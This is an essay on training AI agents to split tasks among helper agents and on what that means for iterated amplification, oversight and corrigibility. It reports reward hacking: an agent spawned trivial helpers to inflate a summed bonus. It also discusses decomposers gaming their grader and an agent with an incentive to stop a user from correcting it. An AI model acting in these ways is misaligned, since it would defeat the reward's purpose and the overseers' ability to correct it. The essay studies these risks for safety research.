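In a separate set of runs on medium crafting tasks, the model solved 89% of tasks when each helper was rewarded for its own subtask, but 79% when helpers shared only the top-level agent's reward. Gandhi and colleagues also think the subtasks act as a natural curriculum, because they are often easier versions of the original task. Wang and colleagues proved the same benefit for chains of permutations.

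### Useful and harmful changes during training

The recursive agent learned to adjust how far it split a task. In the crafting game, its trees were deeper for items that needed more levels of recipes. Training allowed at most six levels of delegation, but the trained agent went as deep as ten when it needed to. On long transcripts, it nearly always split the text once and gave the pieces to a single layer of helpers. On DeepDive, its trees were about three levels deep for questions the single agent could also answer, and four levels deep for questions only the recursive agent answered.

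In the crafting game, this result is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent can look up how many levels of recipes an item needs, and its instructions suggest giving helpers steps in proportion to that number. DeepDive has no such hints, so its results are better evidence that the model learned to judge for itself how much to split a question.

Training also temporarily produced bad habits. Between about steps 40 and 80 of training on long transcripts, the top-level agent started printing the entire transcript into its own context window, which filled up before it could answer. This lowered its score, and with further training it went back to splitting the transcript into pieces without being told to.

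Gandhi and colleagues also tried a version of the bonus that added up the successful helpers instead of averaging them. If an agent solves its task and launches ten helpers on trivial subtasks that all succeed, its reward is 1.4 with the averaged bonus but 5 with the added-up bonus, and most of that 5 has nothing to do with the task. During training with the added-up bonus, the agent learned to launch more and more helpers on easy, unnecessary subtasks. After about 40 training steps, its success rate on the actual task fell sharply.

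Averaging removes the incentive to launch many helpers, and it kept training stable in these runs. Some incentive to create pointless subtasks remains, because a single trivial helper still earns the full bonus of 0.4. A developer would have to discourage this in some other way.

Gandhi and colleagues directly discouraged some kinds of bad delegation. In DeepDive, an AI judge marked a subtask as failed, even if the answer was correct, when the agent had passed nearly the whole question to a helper. The judge was instructed to look for concrete subtasks that didn't overlap. For long transcripts, the agent's instructions suggested pieces of about 32,000 characters and told it to read them rather than search them for keywords. Nobody demonstrated a good split, but people had described one and, in some cases, built that description into the reward. The learned decompositions therefore depend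 more on human ideas than the term "reinforcement learning" might suggest.

### Learning to split from demonstrations

Sandlund gave a model only two tools, one for reading part of a document and one for launching a copy of itself with any instructions it chose. Each copy could take in just 8,000 tokens. Of the untrained models Sandlund tried, Claude Opus 4.6 split documents most sensibly but did it far too often. It cost more than $300 to run on a 100-question test and still got counts wrong.

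The demonstrations taught three patterns:

- For questions where order doesn't matter, such as counting records, an agent gives half of its text to each of two helpers. They do the same until the pieces are small enough to read, and the results are then combined on the way back up.
- For questions where order matters, such as tracking a running total, an agent reads one piece, updates the total, and passes the total and the rest of the document to the next agent.
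- If a piece ends in the middle of a record, the agent reads a little further, 200 tokens at a time, until it has the whole record.

The difficult part is deciding what the helpers should report. One training question asks how many sections of a document have more "named" sentences (those containing a proper noun) than unnamed ones. If each helper counted such sections in its own half and the parent added the two numbers, a section that runs across the middle of the document could be miscounted. Suppose the first part of that section has three named sentences and one unnamed, and the second part has only four unnamed sentences. The first helper would count the section, even though it has five unnamed sentences and only three named ones overall. Each helper therefore has to report the number of named and unnamed sentences for every section in its half, and the top-level agent has to plan for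 this before the helpers start reading.

Sandlund compared the trained model with GPT-5.4, which read each document in one go. These are their average scores on OOLONG-synth, a test that asks for totals and comparisons across long documents:

| Document length in tokens | GPT-5.4 | Sandlund's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.718 | 0.606 |
| 20,000 | 0.666 | 0.540 |
| 40,000 | 0.600 | 0.535 |
| 80,000 | 0.539 | 0.561 |
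| 160,000 | 0.556 | 0.464 |
| 320,000 | 0.479 | 0.470 |

Sandlund concludes that the small model performs as well as GPT-5.4 once documents are longer than 40,000 tokens. The scores at 80,000 and 320,000 tokens fit that conclusion, but at 160,000 the small model is clearly behind. Each score comes from only 30 questions, so either a tie or a difference of 0.09 could easily be due to chance.

Between the shortest and longest documents, GPT-5.4's score fell by a third and the small model's by less than a quarter. This overall trend is more informative than any one row. The small model had trained only on documents of up to 14,000 tokens, so it was applying the demonstrated patterns to documents more than 20 times longer than any in its training data.

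It also seems to have copied a weakness from its demonstrations. When the task was to find the most common words in a document, its score fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000. Sandlund says the model chose a strategy that loses information. In the demonstrations for a similar task, helpers passed on shortened lists of word counts. If each helper reported only the ten most common words in its piece, a word that ranked eleventh in every piece would be lost, even if it were among the ten most common in the whole document. With more pieces, there are more chances to lose a word this way.

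Sandlund also tried reinforcement learning after the demonstrations, with an AI judge scoring the helpers' work as in Gandhi and colleagues' method. Sandlund reports that the results varied a lot and that the model settled on simpler strategies that made it worse overall, but gives no scores for these runs. Sandlund suspects the method would work with much more computation and fairer comparisons between helpers.

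This is a clear case of drift that nobody would endorse, because the model moved away from strategies people had chosen and its performance got worse. Gandhi and colleagues' agent recovered from its bad habit within about 40 steps, while Sandlund's model apparently didn't recover in the time available. The two projects used different models, tasks and amounts of computation, so they don't show which outcome is more typical. But developers can't assume that a decomposition is better just because reinforcement learning produced it.

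### Kimi's agent swarm and recursive language models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trains its models to manage large groups of agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an orchestrator, the agent that splits the task and launches subagents. Reinforcement learning changes only the orchestrator and leaves the subagents frozen, so any improvement during training comes from the orchestrator. If the subagents were trained too, it would be hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from a bad split or from a subagent's mistake.

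The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The first part of Moonshot's reward is for launching subagents, because orchestrators otherwise tended to do everything themselves. But an orchestrator can exploit this by launching many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task, much as Gandhi and colleagues' agent did, so the second part rewards subtasks that subagents finish. The last part rewards the quality of the final result. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on the first two parts, to zero, so by the end of training only the quality of the result is rewarded.

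Moonshot also measures time in a way that favours even splits. When several subagents work at once, only the slowest one counts. If three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the group's time is 30. If the orchestrator divides the same work into 17, 17 and 18 steps, the time falls to 18. Splitting off more small pieces doesn't reduce the time unless it shortens the longest piece.

On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for Kimi K2.5 working alone. On WideSearch, which involves gathering many facts, it scored 79.0% against 72.7%. However, the single agent reached 74.9% on BrowseComp when it discarded its history whenever its context window filled up. Most of the swarm's advantage on that test could therefore come from not running out of context, which doesn't require splitting the task. The swarm was also 3 to 4.5 times as fast on WideSearch,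 a speedup that does depend on dividing the work.

*Kimi K2.5* is the most openly documented industrial example in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), but Moonshot hasn't published enough for others to reproduce the training.

Models can also decompose tasks by writing programs. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored long documents outside the model. The model then wrote code to inspect the documents, split them up and call other models on the pieces. A few lines of code can launch thousands of calls, so the model doesn't have to write out each subtask.

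Most of their experiments involved no extra training, and they help separate the benefit of code from the benefit of delegation. On OOLONG, GPT-5 scored 44% by reading the document directly, 36% when it could use code but not call other models, and 56% when it could do both. On a set of research questions about 1,000 documents, code alone raised its score from 0% to 88%, and calls to other models added only 3 points. Allowing these calls lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on questions about computer code from 66% to 56%. Delegation is therefore useful for some tasks and harmful for others, which is a good reason to train models to choose when to delegate.

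Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of a much larger model working this way. Its scores improved by a median of 28% across four tasks, although the examples came from unrelated subjects. This suggests that some of the skill of splitting tasks is general, and that a small model can learn it from relatively few examples.

### Would a person recognise the splits?

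The models mostly divide tasks in ways that people might. The crafting agent asks helpers to make missing ingredients, the document agents divide up the reading, and the research agents look up one fact at a time. Sandlund's model halves documents because its demonstrations did. In an example on the company's website, Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, 20 "writer" agents each rewrote *The Three-Body Problem* in the style of a different author, such as Virginia Woolf or Borges.

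According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, up to 300 subagents can work through as many as 4,000 steps on a task. The AI, rather than a person, decides how they are organised. At 30 seconds per step, a person would need more than 33 hours to check a task of 4,000 steps. They might recognise any one subtask and still have no clear idea what the whole group was doing.

There are also reasons to expect these particular splits to look familiar. The models learned from human writing and give their instructions in ordinary language. The tasks have an obvious structure, since a recipe lists its ingredients and a document has a beginning and an end. Moonshot didn't tell its orchestrator to split tasks, but it chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their subtasks were smaller versions of the original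 task, as in the 2018 experiments. They leave for later research tasks that divide into quite different jobs, such as finding information, checking it and writing it up.

None of these studies compared the models' splits with how people would have split the same tasks. Gandhi and colleagues measured the depth of their trees, and Moonshot published a word cloud of the roles that its orchestrator created. Neither reported how often a person would have made the same choice or approved of the model's. The developers also chose which examples to publish, so strange splits are unlikely to appear among them.

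### Are trained splits better than hand-written ones?

Comparing a trained decomposer with a single agent shows whether splitting tasks helps, but not whether a model splits them better than people do. Two of the studies come closer to answering the second question.

Gandhi and colleagues compared their recursive agent with chain-of-agents, a fixed workflow in which each agent reads one piece of a document and passes a summary to the next, and a final agent answers the question. On the Oolong-Real transcripts, the workflow scored 0.203 and the recursive agent scored 0.320. But the model in the fixed workflow had been trained to work alone, while the recursive agent had been trained for the kind of teamwork it used here. The workflow also averaged 5.5 steps, compared with about 60 for the recursive agent.

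That comparison therefore combines the effects of a different split, better training and more computation. The recursive agent nearly always divided a transcript once and gave each piece to a helper, so a programmer could write the same split in a few lines of code. A hand-written version might do just as well if its helpers were trained for the job. Unlike that version, the recursive agent can choose a different split for a different task, but a test on documents alone doesn't measure that ability.

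Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, trained a small model to decide whether to split a task, how to split it, and which of nine commercial AI models should do each part. The small model first learned from 61,201 examples produced by a stronger system, then through reinforcement learning on 2,976 questions that the stronger system had failed to answer. The reward depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct, with a small deduction for the cost of the commercial models used.

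The trained model averaged 77.0% across 13 tests, including mathematics, programming and web research. This was about 16% higher than the best competing workflow system, AgentOrchestra, in which people had decided in advance how to split and assign tasks. The trained model also cost roughly a tenth as much per question.

This is the best evidence here that a learned decomposition can beat one designed by people, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from how the model split tasks. The trained model may have done better partly because it learned which commercial model was best at each kind of subtask. It also learned to answer simple questions without splitting them, which saves money and avoids unnecessary mistakes. Cui and colleagues call their approach "selective delegation", and choosing when to delegate and to which model may matter as much as how the tasks are split.

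A fairer test would use the same models and the same amount of computation in every condition, and would train each group's helpers equally on their own subtasks. One group of agents would follow a hand-written split, another would copy splits made by people, and a third would learn its splits from rewards. People would also improve the hand-written split, as Reppert and colleagues did by reworking the steps that failed, but within a fixed number of hours. None of these studies ran that experiment, so the size of any advantage from learning to decompose is still unknown.

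### Where the goal comes from

All of these trained systems had a way to score an answer that didn't depend on how they split the task. A crafting agent is scored on whether it makes the item. The research questions have known answers, and Sandlund built most of the demonstrations around questions whose answers a program could compute. Training could therefore favor whichever decompositions led to good answers.

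Iterated amplification is for tasks without such a score, where the decomposition itself determines what counts as a good answer. If a decomposer stopped asking which riders each transit design would serve badly, no score would fall, and X would learn the new verdicts. By contrast, when Gandhi and colleagues' agent filled its context window with a whole transcript, its answers got worse, its score fell and it changed its approach.

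OpenAI's book summarization model came closer to iterated amplification, because it learned what a good summary was from people's summaries and judgements. But people also fixed how the model divided each book. None of the systems discussed here both learns how to split a task and gets its goal from how people would split it.

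## Does a decomposition that improves by training escape the bitter lesson?

A decomposition that improves by training can escape the bitter lesson only if training includes a way to identify better splits that doesn't depend on how people already split tasks. In board games, the result of each game provides this. In iterated amplification, the decomposer needs some form of human guidance, and nobody yet knows how much that would limit it.

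### Sutton's argument

Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and finds the same four steps again and again:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system.
2. The system gets better in the short term, and the researchers find the work satisfying.
3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way.
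4. A breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which puts far more computation into search and learning.

Sutton thinks the main cause of the bitter lesson is the falling price of computation. Researchers who treat their computing budget as fixed have to rely on what they know, but much more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. He accepts that researchers could both build in knowledge and use more computation, but in practice time spent on one is taken from the other. Hand-built knowledge also tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

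Sutton warns against building in "how we think we think". A hand-written rule for comparing transit designs, with set questions about riders, cost and disruption, would be a clear example, because it would record how planners believe they compare designs, which may not be how they do it. A decomposer trained to copy planners at work is a less clear case, because it may pick up habits they couldn't put into words. But its training still penalizes every departure from those habits, so extra computation can only make the copy more exact.

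Sutton doesn't say how long this takes, and Michael Nielsen, who calls himself a non-expert outsider, points out that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Nielsen also thinks Sutton's chess example is less one-sided than it looks. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second, but it judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge. One feature, about rooks behind pawns that could capture other pawns, was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen guesses that a program that taught itself chess would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. Human decompositions could likewise be the best option for some years and still eventually do worse than learned ones.

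### Reasons to expect an escape

Sutton's third step happens because the built-in knowledge stays in the system. A decomposer that starts from human examples and then trains on something else can drop any habit that doesn't help. Starting from human examples also saves a lot of computation. OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* argues in reply to Sutton that learning everything from first principles would in effect mean rerunning evolution.

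The answering model, X, can already reach the team's answers by any procedure, without following the human tree. This lets it find a faster route to the team's answer, but its training does not reward finding a better answer. For example, if the team never considers a flooded tunnel, X learns to give verdicts that ignore floods.

Computation can also improve the decomposer itself, for instance if a capable X takes over finding subquestions. The scheme then looks much like what Sutton recommends, because amplification is a form of search and distillation is a form of learning, the two methods he says seem to scale without limit.

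Not every rule that people write is a handicap. A Go program that looks ahead splits the question "What is the best move?" into questions about the positions that each move leads to. People designed that split, but it contains almost no knowledge of Go, and DeepMind kept it while removing nearly everything else that people had built in.

### What DeepMind removed from its game programs

The original AlphaGo started by learning from thousands of games between human players. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor that began with random play and learned only from games against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This is some evidence that a human starting point can hold a system back, but DeepMind also changed the networks and the inputs, which could explain some of the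 improvement.

| Program | Human-designed parts that DeepMind removed | Human-designed parts that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, hand-made descriptions of the board, fast random games used to judge positions | The rules, the symmetries of the Go board, the search method, the result |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The use of symmetries, most tuning for individual games | The rules, inputs shaped like the board, the search method, the result |
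| MCTSnets (2018) | Formulas for where to search, what to record and how to combine it | The tree, a perfect simulator, example moves from a conventional search |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules of the game inside the search | The search method, the list of legal moves in the current position, the result |

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) tested AlphaZero against Stockfish, a leading chess program with a handcrafted method for judging positions. AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the other 72, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero's training method was general, but a network trained for chess can't play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. A decomposer for iterated amplification would have to handle very different questions with a single network.

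AlphaZero used the rules of the game to work out what position each move would lead to, which moves were legal there, and whether the game was over. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) went further with MuZero, which replaced all three uses of the rules with a learned model. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, even though its model didn't have to represent the board in any way a person would recognise.

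However, MuZero's search still followed a formula that people had written. At each position in the tree, it explores the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is the probability the network gives it. N is how many times the search has tried any move from this position, n is how many times it has tried this one, and c is close to 1.25 unless N is very large. Suppose N is 100. A move with Q = 0.50 and P = 0.4 that the search has already tried 60 times scores about 0.58. A move with Q = 0.45 and P = 0.3 that it has tried only 10 times scores about 0.79, so the search tries the second move next. People designed this formula to divide the search's attention among moves, and it works for chess, Go and Atari games.

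Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, had already tried learning this part too. Their network stores a list of learned numbers at each position instead of counts and averages. It also learns which positions to explore next and how to pass information back up the tree. They tested it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. With 25 simulated lines of play per move, the network solved 84% of levels. A conventional search with the same number of simulations solved about 30% with a learned evaluation of positions, and about 65% when it also used learned move suggestions.

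The learned search got its training examples from a conventional search that ran about 2,000 simulations per move and solved about 92% of its levels. The learned search came fairly close to that success rate with one-eightieth of the simulations, but didn't exceed it. In that respect it resembles H′, which learns from H. Guez and colleagues say their design could easily use reinforcement learning instead, which would give it a chance to outperform the conventional search.

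### Someone wins at Go

DeepMind could remove so much because it always kept some outside source of correct answers. AlphaZero's training makes this clear. Leaving out a small term that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large, its training tries to minimise

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here v is the network's prediction of the result and z is the actual result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second part is a sum over all legal moves, where p is the probability the network gives a move and π is the share of the search spent on that move. It trains the network to copy the search, much as distillation trains X to copy the amplified team. The first part has no counterpart in iterated amplification. If AlphaZero predicts 0.6 and then loses, its error is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56, however highly the search rated its position. If X gives the team's answer that the second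 transit design is better, its error is close to zero, whether or not that design is better.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019), Christiano called AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept for amplification. One reader, Charlie Steiner, objected that AlphaGo Zero is grounded in reality because someone eventually wins a game of Go, even if both players move at random. Christiano agreed that it is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments. Another reader suggested that amplification is also grounded, because people at the bottom of the tree answer without help. This grounds the simplest answers, but it doesn't test whether the team has combined them well.

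The lack of a result also changes what a better decomposition means. The rules of Go determine the value of a position under perfect play. A poor search rule may approach that value more slowly than a good one, but the target is the same. In amplification, changing the decomposition can change the target. Suppose H scores two transit designs out of ten for usefulness, cost and fairness, then adds up the scores. The first gets 9, 6 and 3, and the second gets 6, 7 and 8, so the second wins by 21 to 18. If the decomposer leaves out fairness, the first wins by 15 to 13. X can learn either verdict equally well.

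This doesn't apply to every question. Halving the exponent and looking for loops both give 2 for σ^13(1), so a decomposer could switch between them without changing the task. The same is true of parts of the transit question, such as how many trains it would take to carry 10,000 passengers an hour. Computation can improve the decomposition fairly safely wherever all correct methods must agree. The difficulty is in choosing which questions matter and how to weigh the answers. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, observed that people tend to measure a Go program's success on one scale, without separating how capable it is from whether it has the right goal. A transit decomposer could become better at forecasting but worse at reflecting what the city cares about.

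### The dilemma

An outside measure of quality would let a decomposer improve freely, but Christiano and colleagues point out that it would also make human decomposition unnecessary. Without one, each way of training the decomposer has a serious drawback.

A decomposer that copies people is limited by human methods. Amplification works only while the team answers better than X alone. Early in training, almost any sensible split helps. Later, X may be so good at the whole question that splitting it the way a planner would only adds mistakes and loses context. The team's answers would then be no better than X's own, and training would stall, which is Sutton's third step. A stalled team can't train a better model, so the problem remains even if Sutton's lesson is about capabilities and not oversight.

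Nobody can say in advance when that point would come. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger as its search time increased to ten seconds per move, about 100 times as much as in training. In Atari games, the same kind of search stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this was because the learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go. A human decomposition might also keep helping for some kinds of question and not others, depending partly on how accurate X's subanswers are.

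A decomposer trained on results doesn't have to stall, but it loses its human anchor unless the results capture what people want. For a transit system, good measures of that take years to arrive, and the ones available sooner are poor substitutes. Wei Dai argued more generally, in the comments on Christiano's post, that a system developers optimise only for efficiency will probably end up more efficient than one they also require to be safe. A developer who keeps the human anchor should therefore expect to build a less efficient system than competitors who drop it.

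Developers could train some branches of the tree on real outcomes, comparing cost estimates with the bills for finished projects and ridership forecasts with later ticket sales. This would remove human habits from the forecasting but not from the weighing. Somebody would still have to decide which forecasts to ask for, though, and a model trained only on accuracy might learn to choose questions that are easy to forecast.

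### Whose knowledge does the lesson concern?

Part of the dilemma comes from treating all human input as the same. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading of Sutton, that scale is all a system needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. She argues that Sutton was writing about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, not that of the people who produce its training data, on whom language models depend heavily. Sutton said in 2025 that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He left open whether systems that learn from experience would overtake them.

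On this reading, the bitter lesson applies to a hand-written H, while an H′ that learns from planners' transcripts is exempt for the same reason language models are. But learning from transcripts may only delay the problem, because if Sutton is right about experience, a decomposer that relies on human transcripts would have the same weakness as language models.

Rogers also argues that relying on people is unavoidable when human knowledge is a large part of what a system has to model. This seems right for the choices that define a good transit system, such as the planners' view that badly served riders matter even if there are few of them. Computation couldn't replace that judgment, because no amount of search would find a truer answer that doesn't depend on people. But the planners' habit of asking about cost before disruption is a method, and a machine may well find a better one.

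A transcript contains both values and rules of thumb, without labels. When planners ask about wheelchair users, a decomposer can't easily tell whether they are expressing a value or using a rule of thumb to predict complaints. If it treats the question as a value, it will keep the question forever. If it treats the question as a rule of thumb, it may replace it with a better predictor of complaints, and then nobody asks whether wheelchair users can board the trains.

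Rogers is sceptical that text written by models can fill the gap, because the models rely on the same human knowledge. This scepticism is too strong where something outside the model can be used to check the text, as a game of Go can be checked against the rules. But it is fair for a decomposer that learns from its own team's suggestions. The team may find new consequences of values that people have already expressed, but it has no new information about values they haven't expressed.

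### Training on approval

A middle way would let the machine find the splits while people judge which ones are good. The decomposer proposes several ways to divide a question, an overseer made up of a person and copies of X scores each one, and the decomposer trains on those scores. Planners then only have to recognize, with help, that a question about flooded tunnels belongs in the split, rather than think of it themselves.

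In Christiano's terms, improving a decomposition by training needs a way of improving a model that preserves its alignment. He accepts that searching for moves that achieve a simple goal in the real world wouldn't preserve it. Letting a model think for longer might, if the model already more or less wants to be aligned. For a decomposer, thinking for longer would mean using more computation to judge whether people would accept a way of splitting a task.

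The scheme assumes that recognising a good split is much easier than finding one, and it needs an overseer that recognises good splits very reliably. Suppose that of 1,000 proposed changes, 100 would improve the decomposition and 900 would make it worse. An overseer that approves 90% of the improvements and only 5% of the rest will approve 90 good changes and 45 bad ones. A third of the approved changes would be harmful even before the decomposer learned which mistakes the overseer tends to make.

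It also assumes that the overseer can still judge splits well as they improve. Silver and Sutton argued, in a passage quoted in notes on *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), that rewards based on human prejudgement usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that people fail to appreciate. Experts scoring AlphaGo's moves one at a time might have marked down some of its unconventional ones and changed their minds only after it won. A planner who wrongly rejects a split never sees a result that would correct the mistake.

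If X helps the overseer, the ceiling may rise as X improves, because the overseer may be able to appreciate better splits. But the overseer also needs a way to decompose its own question, "Is this a good split?" If a model that copies human planners supplies that decomposition, the judging still depends on human method even though the proposals don't, so Sutton's argument applies to the judge. If the newly trained decomposer supplies it, that decomposer helps set the standard for its own reward. Developers could update the judge's decomposer much more slowly than the proposer's, and only after people had reviewed each change. That would slow improvement, perhaps enough to lose the advantage over copying people.

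### What would settle it

The useful test is to give a decomposer more computation with the same amount of human data and measure whether it keeps improving. Silver and colleagues made a similar measurement for AlphaZero and found that its playing strength grew faster with thinking time than Stockfish's did. Results from the trained decomposers in the previous section can't settle the question, because an outside score guided their training.

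Researchers could run an experiment on tasks whose correct answers they know but keep out of training, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2018. They would collect, say, 1,000 human decompositions and 1,000 human judgements of proposed splits, then stop collecting human data. They would freeze X, so that any gain had to come from the decomposer, and train the decomposer with 10 and then 100 times as much computation. They would have to use the same base model throughout, since a newer language model would bring in more human knowledge through its training text.

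| Accuracy on the hidden answers | Overseer's scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Keep rising | The decomposer is finding splits beyond its human examples |
| Levels off | Level off | The human data, the overseer or the frozen X has set a ceiling |
| Levels off or falls | Keep rising | The decomposer is learning to please the overseer |

The researchers could tell the possible ceilings apart by training another decomposer directly on the hidden answers, using the same X. If it did much better, X would not be the obstacle. If it levelled off at the same point, the researchers would need a stronger X to learn anything about human data from the experiment.

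Questions about values have no hidden answers to check against, so the researchers would need planners who took no part in the training to spend several days on each of a small number of transit questions, with all the facts available. The researchers would then check whether more computation brought the system's verdicts closer to the planners'. A decomposer might keep improving on the factual tasks but not on these questions. In that case, computation would have made it independent of human methods only on tasks where somebody could have scored the answers anyway.

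## How much human understanding does the scheme need?

Supporters of iterated amplification expect HCH to be corrigible because of how it splits tasks. Every copy in the tree reasons as a person does, breaks its question down in a way that people understand and approve of, and tries to help whoever asked. Supporters hope that if each branch is helpful and open to correction on its own, the whole tree will be too.

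Drift could undermine this argument, because a trained decomposer may split a question in ways no person would. Yudkowsky doubted the argument even when people do the splitting. If a tree of ordinary people is far more capable than any one of them, the extra ability must come from how they interact. An interaction powerful enough to do that might also make the group incorrigible, even if each person in it is corrigible.

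### Four strengths of understanding

Planners could "understand" how a trained decomposer compares transit designs in four different senses:

| Strength of understanding | What the planners can do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading each step | Follow every subquestion and answer, and say whether it is sensible | Sensible steps may add up to a bad strategy |
| Seeing why the whole strategy works | Explain why these subquestions, combined in this way, lead to good verdicts | The best strategies may be too complicated for anyone to explain |
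| Getting a trustworthy explanation from AI assistants | Ask what the strategy does and why, and rely on the reply | The assistants may miss something or mislead them |
| Endorsing only the rule that produced the strategy | Approve the training method without examining the splits | The method may produce splits that they would reject |

A person can have either of the first two without the other. Anyone who knows why halving the exponent works can trust the rule for permutations without following the calculations, and someone else could follow every calculation without knowing why the rule works.

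How much understanding the scheme needs depends on what is supposed to make it safe. The argument for HCH assumes that a person would take and approve every step, so it relies on people reading each one. Sam Bowman, an AI researcher at Anthropic, set a higher standard in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He hopes to trace every answer that people rely on back to a setting in which "the human fully understood why that answer is correct". People would use AI to reach that understanding, but would defer to it very little. Under this standard, a decomposer could improve only as long as people could still see why its strategy worked.

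Christiano asks for less human understanding. He wants people to supply the optimisation that makes a system's picture of the world good, so that they understand how the optimisation works, but he doesn't expect them to understand everything in the picture. He would also add an overseer that can explain what the resulting system knows, so his approach depends on those explanations being trustworthy.

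Some developers might be content to endorse only the training rule, but they would then have no second chance to notice a mistake. For example, a small penalty for each subquestion is a reasonable rule, but it can gradually remove the subquestion about badly served riders.

### Two harmless questions

Reading each step can fail even when people decide how to split every task. Christiano gives the example of asking "What does the user want?" and then "What behaviour is best according to those values?"

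Imagine that the user is a mayor choosing between a cheap line and a fast one. The cheap line is worth 10 to her if she cares most about running costs, and 0 if she cares most about speed. For the fast line, it is the other way round. The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that she cares most about running costs. It could ask her, but the delay would cost 1. Whether asking seems worthwhile depends on what the agent does with its guess:

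| How the agent treats its guess | Value of building the cheap line now | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| As a fact: she wants low running costs | 10 | 9 |
| As a fixed target: 70% running costs, 30% speed | 7 | 6 |
| As a guess about what she wants | 7 | 9 |

An agent has a reason to ask only if it treats its guess as uncertain. If it treats the guess as a fact, it may try to prevent people from correcting it, which is much worse than staying silent. Suppose it predicts a 30% chance that the mayor will cancel the cheap line. The plan's expected value then falls from 10 to 7, so preventing her from cancelling the line looks like a gain of 3. Christiano calls the result incorrigible because of this incentive.

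Christiano's rewording, which asks what the agent should do given its best guess about the user's values, corresponds to the last row of the table. Wei Dai had assumed that the original version would allow for uncertainty about the user's values. Christiano replied that uncertainty isn't enough, because the agent must also represent that these are supposed to be *her* values. The fixed target in the table, for example, includes both possibilities, but nothing the mayor says could change it, so asking her is a waste of time.

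William Saunders suggested that the original question might be acceptable if the agent optimised only mildly, or if it didn't use a better model of the user for the second question than for the first. But Christiano thought the question would never be reliably corrigible, however good the model and however mild the optimisation. He would also want an agent planning backwards from a goal to notice and reject any step that involves stopping "this meddlesome human" from interfering.

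Dai and Saunders both misread the example, even though they knew the scheme better than almost anyone. Dai guessed that it had confused more than 80% of readers too. None of them could see exactly why the strategy fails, though they could all read the two questions. Christiano admitted he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible.

The argument for HCH therefore depends on people understanding more than the individual steps. Preventing drift wouldn't help here, because it would preserve the bad pair of questions. A decomposer that drifted from Christiano's first wording to his second would agree less with its original human demonstrations, but it would be safer.

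### An overseer that knows what the decomposer knows

People would not need much direct understanding if the overseer met a condition called universality. Roughly, an overseer is universal if it has all the information that the computation it oversees has. Suppose a decomposer has learned that its grader never checks for the subquestion about badly served riders, and drops the subquestion for that reason. A universal overseer would have this information too. It could warn the planners or give the decomposer a lower score, so the planners would not have to work out what was happening inside the network.

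Christiano's definition compares the beliefs of an overseer, A, with those of a computation, C. People can easily find out what A believes by asking it. C may not answer questions, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. For example, if C is a chess program, one could assume that it is trying to win and work out what it believes the rules are.

A can't be more accurate than C about everything, because even a foolish guess is sometimes right. Christiano therefore judges the two from the viewpoint of somebody deciding which to trust. Let E stand for that person's expectations and Eᴬ for the overseer's. The overseer's beliefs dominate C's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

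E[X | Φ] = E[Eᴬ(X) | Φ]

If an overseer A dominates C, planners who learn that A expects a tram line to cost £2 billion and C expects £3 billion should expect it to cost about £2 billion. A method of building overseers is universal if it produces an A that dominates C for every possible C. Christiano is mainly interested in methods where A is only slightly more powerful than C.

This is a demanding condition because training can find patterns that nobody designed. An image classifier might detect a particular curve that is common in pictures of dogs. If the classifier has worked well in the past, people have some reason to trust what the curve implies about a new picture, so a universal overseer has to know what it implies too.

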